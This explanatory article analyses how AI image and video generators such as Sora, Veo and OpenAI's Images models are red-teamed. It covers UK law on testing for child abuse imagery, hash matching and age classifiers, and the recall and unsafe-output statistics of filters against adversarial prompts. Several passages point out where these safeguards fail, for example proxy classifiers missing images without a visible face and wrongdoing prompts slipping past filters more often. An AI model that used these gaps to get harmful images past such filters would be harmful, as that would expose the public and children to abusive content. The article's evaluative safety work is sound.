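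Some harms in a video appear only across a sequence of frames, so a tester has to watch the whole clip to notice them. A clip might show ordinary objects in every frame but demonstrate something dangerous when played. It might also show two real events in an order that makes one seem to cause the other.

Videos with sound may contain spoken threats, hate or false claims that aren't visible, so OpenAI scanned transcripts of Sora 2's audio. But transcripts record only the words, so scanning them can miss an impersonation in which a cloned voice says something harmless, like "please call me back".

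OpenAI's rules treat a voice as part of someone's likeness. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several talent agencies and the actor Bryan Cranston issued a joint statement on protecting voices and likenesses in October 2025, after users had made videos of Cranston without his consent. For a separate text-to-speech product, OpenAI's *Service terms* require customers to get express consent before reproducing anyone's voice and to disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

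OpenAI also tried to block music in Sora that imitated living artists or existing works, but conceded that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio.

Google found that Veo 3 could turn a photograph into a "quite good" deepfake, but the results were worse than those of dedicated deepfake tools and harder to control, especially the speech. Veo also tended to make cinematic footage with frequent cuts and dramatic camera angles, which made realistic coercive videos difficult to produce. I wouldn't take much comfort from this now, because these were one model's limits in 2025, and OpenAI has since warned that the greater realism of Images 2.0 and 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes if safeguards failed.

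### Dangerous knowledge in pictures

A picture can also be dangerous because it's accurate. A novice might understand a labelled diagram of something they couldn't follow in writing. Developers initially saw little risk here. In December 2024, OpenAI had no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and considered these risks beyond the scope of a video tool.

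Google tested Veo 3 more directly. For cybersecurity and related risks, it checked whether the model could make tutorials on basic hacking skills, viral videos that raised money, or training data for harmful robots. It found little evidence of danger. Veo was poor at writing legible text, and small errors often made the videos look clearly fake.

For weapons, Google asked Veo for labelled educational videos, visual comparisons of materials, footage of storage sites, and fake attacks that could cause panic if people believed them. It judged that Veo's knowledge of nuclear physics, explosives and missiles was too limited to meaningfully help someone planning harm. The assessment's heading also includes chemical and biological weapons, but the tests and findings Google describes concern the other types.

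Inaccuracy protects against some of these uses better than others. A diagram with the wrong parts is useless as a guide, but fake footage of an attack only has to convince frightened people for a few hours, and most of them don't know what a particular explosion should look like.

By April 2026, accurate images had become a concern. After the bioweapons expert warned that a few pictures from Images 2.0 could help a novice, OpenAI applied the safeguards it would use for a model with high capability in biology. Its safety reasoning model checks every input and output against the new biological policy.

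OpenAI tested this check on 772 images in the biological risk category. It reported that recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar text systems, but gave no figures. It's unclear how the test measured precision. If all 772 images broke the policy, there were no harmless ones for the filter to flag by mistake.

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on biology and cybersecurity with questions it already used for language models. It told the image model to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither version of the model reached the "High" threshold in either subject, though OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. Testing cybersecurity was a change. Five months earlier, OpenAI had argued that Images 2.0 posed no meaningful cyber risk because image models can't write and run code in the way large-scale attacks would require.

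These results don't contradict the expert's finding about Images 2.0, because the expert considered whether a picture would help a novice, while the later test measured whether the model could answer questions correctly. A model might fail difficult biology questions and still draw a clear diagram of something simpler. The later test therefore provides little evidence of how useful Images 2.5's diagrams would be, and OpenAI doesn't report having an expert repeat the earlier exercise with that model.

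### What the lists treat thinly

Copyright gets far less space than sexual content or violence. OpenAI's current usage policy covers intellectual property in a clause that also covers hacking and property damage. Its 2025 guidance for images and videos has one sentence on the subject. Google Cloud forbids customers from using its services to violate intellectual property rights, and describes the relevant Veo filter only as "guardrails related to third-party content".

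The companies do more in practice than these clauses suggest. GPT-4o's image generator refused requests for the style of a living artist. The first Sora rewrote such requests and replaced brand names with generic descriptions, and OpenAI later accepted takedown requests from creators. But copyright isn't one of the categories in OpenAI's published safety results for Sora 2 or Images 2.5, and Google doesn't name it among the content areas it tested for Veo 3. This may be because infringement is hard to judge from the output alone. A picture of a famous cartoon character could be licensed, a parody or a violation, depending on permission and the law.

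OpenAI's newest results also don't report likeness separately. For Images 2.5, the company put fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "other", along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards, so readers can't tell how well the filters protect real people. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also omit the bias results that OpenAI published for GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the newer models still produce the same gender 20 times in a row.

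## How can developers test for child abuse imagery when making it is a crime?

Testers usually check a filter by trying to get a forbidden picture past it. If they succeed with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), they may have committed a serious crime, even if they were trying to make the product safer. Developers therefore rely on indirect methods. They clean the training data, compare uploads with lists of known abuse images, and check separately whether their filters recognise children and sexual content. Britain has passed a law that could permit direct testing, but it doesn't appear to protect any testers yet.

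### What the law forbids

In Britain, an image can be illegal even if the child in it doesn't exist. In 1994, Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", which include any image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. A 2009 law covers certain non-photographic images of children. A lawyer interviewed in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) sees a grey area between the two laws, where an image is highly realistic but still recognisably artificial. The grey area doesn't help testers much, since the image can be illegal under either law.

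The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concluded that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so they can't tell when a safeguard fails or whether a fix works. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online, warned in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could create criminal images inadvertently.

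US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real minors in sexually explicit conduct, as well as pictures altered to show an identifiable child in such conduct. Separate obscenity provisions can apply to drawings. Images of wholly invented children raise a free-speech question. The Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* in 2002, and Congress passed a narrower one the following year. But a company could hardly base a testing programme on this uncertainty, because testers can't know beforehand how realistic an image will be or whether the child will resemble a real one.

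One federal possession offence has a defence for people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. That might help an engineer who found an image by accident, but not a team that set out to make hundreds.

OpenAI red-teamed Sora for child safety "in compliance with legal restrictions" and in line with recommendations from Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology to combat child sexual abuse. OpenAI didn't explain which tests the restrictions ruled out. It has since published a blueprint for stronger child protection in the US, with feedback from Thorn, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of online abuse. The blueprint only proposes policies, so it can't protect a tester from prosecution.

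### Britain's plan for authorised testers

The UK government announced a plan on 12 November 2025 in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Ministers would authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to check a model's safeguards before release.

The resulting law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Its testing provisions came into force on 29 June, but they only give a minister the power to create a defence. Before a tester can use it:

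1. The minister has to write regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.
2. Parliament has to approve the regulations in draft.
3. The minister has to authorise the tester, which doesn't require another vote.

Ministers don't appear to have made the regulations as of mid-November 2026. If they haven't, a British developer who generates CSAM during a test has no more legal protection than before the Act.

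The Act doesn't name the testers. The government's memorandum refers to organisations with "a legitimate need" to test or investigate the technology, and also allows for testers inside government. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover costs. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Act doesn't specify who could see the images, how long a tester could keep them or how securely they would have to be stored. These details will probably decide whether companies use the scheme.

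The defence could also cover testing for extreme pornography and for non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of adults. The Act's list of relevant offences includes creating a fake intimate image of an adult, so some NCII tests a developer might run in Britain raise a similar legal problem, although CSAM carries heavier stigma and penalties.

Another part of the Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed or adapted for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence wasn't yet in force in late August 2026. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, it targets people who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers whose products others misuse. An authorised tester may still need the new defence to possess and examine such a model.

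The IWF welcomed the plan. The children's charity NSPCC also supported it but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister, when asked about a legal requirement to test, pointed to existing offences, platforms' duties to remove CSAM and the bill then before Parliament. The NSPCC has a good point, because a voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that already want to find their failures.

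The problem is growing quickly. The IWF had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2025 by the November announcement, up from 199 in 2024. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in all of 2025, which the government gives as a 26,385% increase, implying only 13 the year before. In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal, compared with more than 4,500 in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*. The research institute Childlight found a much steeper rise in reports, from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, but cautioned that better detection and reporting might explain some of it.

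These figures don't show how many of the images came from commercial products with filters. Offenders also take off-the-shelf models and train them further on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, according to the government's factsheet. Testing a company's filters before release can't stop someone from running an altered model without those filters.

### Cleaning the data and matching known files

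The earliest safeguard is to keep abuse images out of the training data. OpenAI says it does this when sourcing data for Sora. Thorn's guidance for AI companies also covers later stages. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) tracks commitments to safeguard products from abusive content and conduct, host models responsibly, and keep working on child safety after release.

Even clean training data leaves a risk, because a model may combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and legal pictures of naked adults. A developer can reduce this risk by excluding either kind of picture, but a model trained without pictures of children can't illustrate a school brochure, and one trained without pictures of naked adults will be worse at anatomy and life drawing.

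Developers use hash matching to find known abuse images in training data or among uploads. A program turns each picture into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that experts have already identified as abuse. Meta's PDQ system, for example, produces a hash of 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The distance between two pictures is the number of bits that differ between their hashes, so an identical copy has a distance of 0 and a slightly altered one usually has a small distance. Hive's *CSAM Detection* documentation describes a commercial system that returns such a distance with each match and lets the developer choose how close a match has to be.

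This lets a company check uploads without holding the abuse images itself. The company can also block a match without making an employee look at it, as the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* notes. NCMEC maintains lists of known CSAM and AI-generated CSAM, and the IWF offers a matching service for small businesses, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. For Sora, OpenAI checked every uploaded image and video with Thorn's Safer software, rejected confirmed matches and reported them to NCMEC.

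Developers can test hash matching legally. They could add the hash of a harmless picture to a test list, upload the picture, and see whether the system blocks it. But hash matching is of little use against a generator's own output, because a newly generated image isn't on any list.

### Classifiers for new images

Developers need a classifier to catch images that nobody has catalogued. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. A direct classifier learns from confirmed abuse images, held by organisations such as NCMEC or the IWF. A proxy system combines a nudity detector with an age estimator and flags an image as possible CSAM if it appears to show both nudity and a child. Companies can build a proxy system without possessing illegal material.

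The proxy approach has predictable gaps. An age estimator that relies on faces won't help if the child's face is out of view, and a nudity detector may miss an abusive picture that isn't explicit. François and colleagues argue that direct classifiers can recognise more of these images.

OpenAI used both kinds of tool for Sora. It ran Thorn's CSAM classifier on uploads to find abuse images that weren't on a list, and a general moderation classifier to catch sexual content involving minors. It also built a classifier that predicts whether a picture shows someone under 18 or a caption refers to a minor. If a user asked Sora to animate a picture and the classifier predicted that it showed someone under 18, Sora rejected the request. If a text prompt referred to a child, OpenAI applied stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content.

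### Sora's under-18 classifier, by the numbers

OpenAI tested the under-18 classifier on 4,974 images. Its policy was to flag images of realistic children and allow images of fictitious ones, such as cartoons, if they weren't sexual.

| Images | Total | Flagged as a child | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% |
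| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 99.3% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% |

The percentages come from the counts. OpenAI's card has the figures for realistic and fictitious adults the other way round, apparently by mistake.

The classifier flagged 1,555 of the 1,589 images of realistic children and missed 34, a recall of 97.9%. It also flagged 366 images that it should have allowed, so its precision was 80.9% across the 1,921 images it flagged. Cartoon children accounted for 323 of those 366 mistakes, so the classifier was good at telling children from adults but much worse at telling a drawing of a child from a photograph.

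Almost a third of the test images showed realistic children. Few products would receive such a mix of uploads, and precision depends on it. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the precision would be

precision = 0.979C / (0.979C + 0.026A + 0.007F + 0.308K)

where C is the number of realistic children, A realistic adults, F fictitious adults and K fictitious children. The second and third rows of this table are invented examples, each with 1,000 images:

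| Mix | C | A | F | K | Flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, scaled to 1,000 and rounded | 319 | 275 | 194 | 211 | 386 | 81% |
| Mostly photographs of adults | 10 | 940 | 25 | 25 | 42 | 23% |
| Mostly cartoons | 10 | 190 | 300 | 500 | 171 | 6% |

Recall is 97.9% in every row, but on the cartoon site about 16 of every 17 flags would be mistakes. That many mistakes may be tolerable if a flag only stops Sora from animating a drawing, but would be disastrous if each flag led to a police report.

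OpenAI also acknowledged that age-prediction models can be racially biased and may systematically underestimate the ages of people from some groups. Adults from those groups would then have more of their pictures blocked. Overestimating children's ages is more dangerous because it would give them less protection. OpenAI's results aren't broken down by race, so readers can't tell from them whether either error occurred.

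### Why two good tests don't add up to one

Suppose a filter blocks an image only if one detector finds a child and another finds sexual content. In separate tests, each detector catches 95% of what it should. The filter would block about 90% of abuse images (0.95 × 0.95) if the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, and 95% if they always missed the same images.

But this calculation assumes that both detectors would work as well on abuse images as they did in the tests, which is doubtful. A developer can legally test an age detector on ordinary photographs of children, where clothes, toys and classrooms may help it. The developer can test a sexual-content detector on images of adults, whose bodies look different. An abuse image may lack the clues that each detector relied on, so the true figure could be well below 90%.

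Sora's design avoids part of this problem. OpenAI forbids explicit sexual content regardless of age, so its filters should block an explicit image even if they mistake a child for an adult. Age matters more for suggestive images, which OpenAI judges more strictly if it has found a reference to a minor in the request. A mistake about age can then lead the system to apply the looser threshold for sexual content and allow an image it should have blocked.

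Developers can test the combination using text alone, much as OpenAI tested the language model in front of DALL·E 3. But someone has to generate the images to find out what the generator would draw in response to an innocent-looking request. Britain's scheme would let authorised testers do this.

### The missing performance data

François and colleagues argued in April 2026 that companies rely on child-safety classifiers without knowing how well they work. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, and said that a safety engineer typically can't find out whether a product uses the direct or the proxy method. Engineers also lack error rates for AI-generated images, for video, and for children of different skin tones. Without these figures, they may choose a bad threshold or give up on the tool. Two of the five authors work at ROOST, which builds open-source safety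 tools, so they have a stake, but the missing information would be useful to any buyer.

Vendors could object that publishing a classifier's weaknesses would help offenders evade it. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a company aware of a gap can cover it with human review or another safeguard. Their argument is persuasive for publishing overall error rates, but less so for publishing detailed descriptions of the images a classifier misses, which might be better shared privately with the companies that use it.

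A vendor also can't easily assemble a test set that is illegal to possess. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted organisation such as NCMEC or the IWF could keep verified images on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive only the results, broken down by the kind of content and the people shown. This would test a classifier on images that combine childhood and sexual content without creating new abuse images, but it wouldn't show what an image generator can produce.

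OpenAI responded to part of the complaint on 16 November 2026, when it released its own CSAM classifier and the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026). The card has sections on evaluation, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier, which has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted.

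*OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's evaluation, the new classifier would have flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abuse images. OpenAI's claim that each flag was about twice as likely to be correct follows from this, since 1 divided by 0.52 is about 1.9. But the comparison doesn't show what share of flags were correct (precision), which could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 77%. Nor does it show what share of all abuse images the classifier found (recall), because both tools could have missed the same images.

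Early users reported more specific results. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts AI models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. That is its precision on the images it was surest about, so its overall precision at fal may be lower. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children, which measures recall for only that kind of content. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate depends partly on the company's rules on bans.

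More companies may soon have to choose such a tool, because the British regulator Ofcom plans to require certain online services to detect previously unknown CSAM automatically from early 2027, if Parliament approves. OpenAI's comparison used images that people had uploaded, so makers of image generators can't learn from it how often the classifier would catch an abuse image that a generator had just made.

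## How well do the filters do on the developers' own tests?

When OpenAI tests its image generators with prompts written to produce forbidden images, such an image reaches the user in about 0.8% to 2.1% of attempts. OpenAI has also published scores of 96.1% and 99.1% for one of those generators. These figures are consistent because they are percentages of different things.

### Two scores from one test

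In April 2026, OpenAI ran 3,112 adversarial prompts through ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its ordinary "instant" mode. An automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images (22.0%) broke OpenAI's rules. The safety stack has two layers, a prompt check and an output filter, and OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 images each layer would have stopped.

| Violating images | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
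|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Output filter missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The output filter caught 598 images, and the prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 that the output filter missed. That leaves 27 that neither layer caught. The two published scores are:

combined recall = (598 + 60) / 685 = 96.1%

safe output = (2,427 + 658) / 3,112 = 99.1%

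The 2,427 in the second formula are the images that the grader found harmless. They raise the safe output score, even though they were harmless without any filtering. With no filters, Images 2.0 would still have scored 78.0% on safe output, because most of the adversarial prompts didn't produce a forbidden image.

The unsafe output rate combines the behaviour of the model with that of the filters:

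unsafe output rate = share of prompts that produce a violating image × share of those images that the filters miss

For instant mode, the unsafe output rate is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.87%, which is one prompt in 115. This rate is better than recall for judging how often this kind of attack succeeds against the whole product, but recall is better for judging the filters themselves.

Neither number measures over-refusal. The filters may have blocked some of the 2,427 harmless images too, but OpenAI didn't report how many.

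### What the second layer adds

With only the output filter, 87 violating images (2.8% of all prompts) would have reached the user, compared with 156 (5.0%) with only the prompt layer. Using both reduced the number to 27.

If the two layers made unrelated mistakes, we could calculate how many images both would miss:

685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

The actual number was 27, so the mistakes overlapped somewhat. The prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the output filter also caught, but only 69% of those that the output filter missed. Chance might explain this gap. By a standard statistical test, one at least this large would appear about 5% of the time even if the mistakes were unrelated. But some overlap would not be surprising, because a subtle request can lead to a subtle picture, which makes both layers' jobs harder. A developer who tested each layer separately and multiplied the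 miss rates would have underestimated the failures by about a quarter.

### Why a lower recall can be just as safe

OpenAI ran the same prompts through the thinking mode of Images 2.0.

| Images 2.0 | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Output filter recall | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prompt layer recall | 77.2% | 47.8% |
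| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Safe output | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters missed 12.5% of violating images in thinking mode, compared with 4% in instant mode. But the model produced violating images less than a third as often in thinking mode, so the rate of unsafe outputs was almost the same in both modes. In thinking mode, 6.7% of images were violating and the filters missed 12.5% of those, which gives an unsafe output rate of about 0.84%.

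OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violating images to training that taught thinking mode to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, but it doesn't explain why recall fell. The most likely reason is that thinking mode had already made the blatant requests safe, so the remaining violating images were harder to recognise. The steep drop in the prompt layer's recall fits this explanation. If the filters had caught 96.1% of thinking mode's violating images, the unsafe output rate would have been about 0.26%. Making the model safer therefore reduced unsafe output by less than the drop in violating images, from 22.0% to 6.7%, would suggest.

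The thinking mode result is also less precise than its larger sample suggests. The first run produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to get more. Repeated runs of the same prompt will often give similar results, so 6,944 images from 3,112 prompts provide less information than images from 6,944 different prompts would. And 6,944 isn't a multiple of 3,112, so some prompts presumably contributed more images than others.

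The difference between instant mode's 99.1% and thinking mode's 99.2% means very little. With 27 failures in 3,112 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for instant mode's unsafe output rate runs from about 0.6% to 1.3%, and thinking mode's rate is well within that range.

### Images 2.5, category by category

In September 2026, OpenAI reported its results for Images 2.5 in a new format. It sorted prompts by outcome: the user got a harmless image, the safety stack blocked the request, or the user got a violating image. It tested two variants of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 again as a baseline. The next table gives OpenAI's unsafe output rates. The last column, calculated from OpenAI's figures for Sunburst, is the share of prompts that were blocked divided by the share that were either blocked or produced a violating image.

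| Category | Unsafe output: Sunburst | Unsafe output: Flare | Unsafe output: Images 2.0 | Blocked / (blocked + shown), Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% | 99% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% | 96% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% | 95% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% | 96% |
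| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% | 78% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% | 94% |
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% | 95% |

The results differed most between sexual content and wrongdoing. The safety stack blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts sent to Sunburst, and 0.52% ended with a violating image. Of the wrongdoing prompts, 86.9% produced something harmless, 10.2% were blocked, and 2.86% ended with a violating image. The unsafe output rate was therefore five to six times higher for wrongdoing than for sexual content. A better measure of the filters counts only the prompts that led to a block or a violating image. Of those, about 22% of the wrongdoing prompts got past the filters, compared with about 0.6% of the sexual ones.

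The last column would equal recall if every blocked prompt would have produced a violating image, but a prompt check can also block requests that would have produced harmless ones. If a fifth of the blocked wrongdoing prompts would have produced harmless images, the filters' recall on wrongdoing would be about 74% instead of 78%. OpenAI's recall figure for Images 2.0 in April didn't have this problem, because OpenAI counted only images that the grader had found in violation.

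The overall rate also depends on how many prompts of each kind OpenAI put in the test. With the same model and filters, Sunburst's unsafe output rate would be about 1.7% if half the prompts were sexual and half were about wrongdoing, but about 0.75% if there were nine sexual prompts for every one about wrongdoing.

### What "not statistically significant" means here

Sunburst's overall unsafe output rate was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference, either overall or in any category. There were few failures. The extremism percentages, for example, fit a single failure among 39 prompts, by Images 2.0. The wrongdoing percentages fit seven failures for Sunburst, eight for Flare and six for Images 2.0 among 245 prompts. A model with no failures in 39 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 7%.

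OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two versions on the same prompts. The test ignores prompts on which both versions had the same outcome. If the versions are equally safe, each remaining prompt is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as the real one. If five prompts all favoured the newer version, the probability would be:

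2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%

This is above the usual 5% threshold, but with six prompts it would be 3.1%. So a newer version can't show a significant improvement unless the older one failed on at least six prompts. Going by the smallest counts that fit the percentages, Images 2.0 failed on fewer than six prompts in six of the nine categories. Even a perfect score for Images 2.5 in those categories would not have been a significant improvement.

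Both new variants had slightly more failures for wrongdoing than Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that these "minor regressions" weren't statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a real decline.

OpenAI found some statistically significant changes in the other two outcomes. The share of adversarial prompts that produced a harmless image, meaning one the rules allow, rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, while the share of blocked prompts fell. OpenAI didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. The two tables contain 60, so about three could appear significant by chance alone. OpenAI marked 12 as significant, and the significant overall changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

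### Images 2.6

OpenAI tested Images 2.6, released in November 2026, on 3,077 difficult prompts. The unsafe output rate was 1.72% for Sunburst and 2.14% for the faster Flare, according to Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). Those rates correspond to about 53 and 66 images.

Both rates are higher than in September, when the same two variants of Images 2.5 scored 1.09% and 1.41%. But OpenAI also compared each new variant with its predecessor, and Arab 48 reports that the overall differences weren't statistically significant. Much of the apparent rise may therefore be due to a change in the test rather than weaker filters.

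The rates come from an evaluation of images, so they may not apply to the short animations that Images 2.6 can also make. OpenAI added safeguards for animations, some stricter than those for still images, but Arab 48 reports that the company still finds violations involving movement hard to detect.

### The scores for Sora

OpenAI tested the first version of Sora on about 200 violating samples per category. For nudity and suggestive content, it reported that the input checks stopped 97.25% of the samples and that the score after the output checks was 97.59%. The output checks added only 0.34 percentage points, or roughly one sample, perhaps because the input checks easily recognised the prompts in this test.

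A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate of a filter's catch rate. If a filter catches 195 of 200 violating samples, it scores 97.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.3% to 98.9%, so the filter could be missing between one violating sample in 90 and one in 18. A developer would need nearly 4,000 violating samples per filter to reliably distinguish a 97% filter from a 98% one, assuming each filter was tested on separate samples.

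OpenAI reported 98.23% recall and 88.80% precision for a filter against deceptive election content, so about one flag in nine was a mistake. The test used roughly 500 synthetic prompts, which may be easier to recognise than requests from someone who wants to deceive voters and has a reason to hide it.

OpenAI tested Sora 2 differently, running the prompts through a version of the model trained to comply with every request and then applying the production filters to the resulting videos. It reported the share of unsafe videos that the filters blocked, or recall ("not_unsafe"), and the share of benign videos that they allowed ("not_overrefuse").

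| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Benign videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Nudity and sexual content, using someone's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Nudity and sexual content, without anyone's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The second column reflects how often the filters block benign videos, which the results for the image generators don't show. If the filters received 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 benign videos about self-harm, they would miss only three of the unsafe ones but block 54 of the benign ones. For violence and gore, they would miss 49 and wrongly block 30. OpenAI may have set a stricter threshold for self-harm because it considered a miss more harmful than a mistaken block.

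In the two rows on sexual content, the filters blocked more of the unsafe videos and allowed more of the benign ones when the video used someone's likeness. A different threshold can't explain this, because a stricter filter should block more unsafe videos but allow fewer benign ones. Either the filters were better at recognising that kind of content, or the test videos were easier to classify.

The benign videos in OpenAI's tests probably also came from adversarial prompts, so many of them may have been close to breaking the rules. Mistaken blocks would presumably be rarer for an ordinary user making a birthday video than they were in these tests.

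### When the grader is wrong

All of these scores depend on a person or model deciding which outputs actually break the rules. Taking the consensus of ten judgements, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0, removes most random mistakes. If each judgement were right 90% of the time and the mistakes were unrelated, at least six of the ten would be right 99.8% of the time. But if the grader misunderstands a rule or can't read a small detail in the picture, it will probably make the same mistake all ten times.

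If the grader labels a violating image as harmless, the image counts as a safe output. Suppose the grader mislabeled 1% of the 2,427 images it passed in instant mode, and the filters missed those images too. That would add about 24 failures, nearly doubling the unsafe output rate from 0.87% to 1.6% and lowering recall from 96.1% to 92.8%. The filters could well miss the same images, because the grader and OpenAI's safety reasoning model both check images against OpenAI's content rules and may make some of the same mistakes.

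The grader can also mark a harmless image as violating. If the filters correctly allow that image, the test counts it as a filter failure. The grader and the filters disagreed on all 27 missed images, so the grader's false alarms are likely to be more common among them than among the images that both flagged. If ten of the 27 were harmless, the unsafe output rate would be 0.55%.

A person could look through 27 images in a few minutes, but OpenAI's account of the test doesn't mention a human check. Finding violations among the 2,427 images that the grader passed would take longer, though reviewing a random few hundred would give some idea of how many there were. For Images 2.5, OpenAI acknowledged that the automated labels "may contain errors" but didn't estimate how many.

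### Why scores from different cards don't compare

OpenAI reported an unsafe output rate for Images 2.0 of 0.87% in instant mode in April and 1.64% in September. The second rate is almost twice the first, though the product name is the same. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader, the filters or how it counted, and readers can't tell which mattered most. A comparison between two different products across two cards could be off by at least as much.

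Comparing Sora 2 with the image generators is harder still. Sora 2's 95.1% for violence is a recall score, so it should be compared with Images 2.0's 96.1% recall, not its 99.1% safe output score. We would need to know what share of prompts lead to a violating video to convert it into a safe output score. If 22% did, as in the Images 2.0 test, the score would be 98.9%. If 80% did, which is possible for a model trained to comply with everything, it would be 96.1%, even though the filters would catch the same share of violating videos.

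Comparing results between companies is even harder, because they may use different rules as well as different tests. *A Safety Report* gives safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on a public benchmark called T2ISafety. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's generators, at 99%, are safer, because OpenAI wrote its own prompts and judged the results by its own rules.

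The most reliable comparisons are between versions that a developer tested at the same time, on the same prompts and with the same grader. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 and Images 2.0 this way. A score from a single card is more useful for finding weak categories than for ranking products.

### From a test score to the real world

An unsafe output rate of 1.72% doesn't mean that 1.72% of users, or of images, break the rules. It applies to prompts that OpenAI wrote to cause trouble, and most people never write one. To estimate the number of violating images that users actually receive, we can use this formula:

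violating images = N × [a × u + (1 − a) × b]

where N is the number of images people request, a is the share of requests that are adversarial, u is the unsafe output rate for those requests, and b is the rate for ordinary requests.

We can use the 4 billion images a week that CIOL reported for ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API as a rough value for N, although that figure counts images made, not requests. We can use the 1.72% from Images 2.6 Sunburst for u. OpenAI hasn't published a or b in its results for these generators, so the first column in the table below is an assumption. We also set b to zero, which leaves out ordinary requests.

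| Assumed share of adversarial requests | Adversarial requests a week | Violating images a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 40,000 | about 700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 million | about 69,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 40 million | about 690,000 |

The answer varies a thousandfold depending on a number that only OpenAI could estimate, while the difference between 1.72% for Sunburst and 2.14% for Flare changes it by about a quarter. Ordinary requests could matter too, since a failure rate of one in a million would add about 4,000 violating images a week, more than the adversarial requests contribute in the first row.

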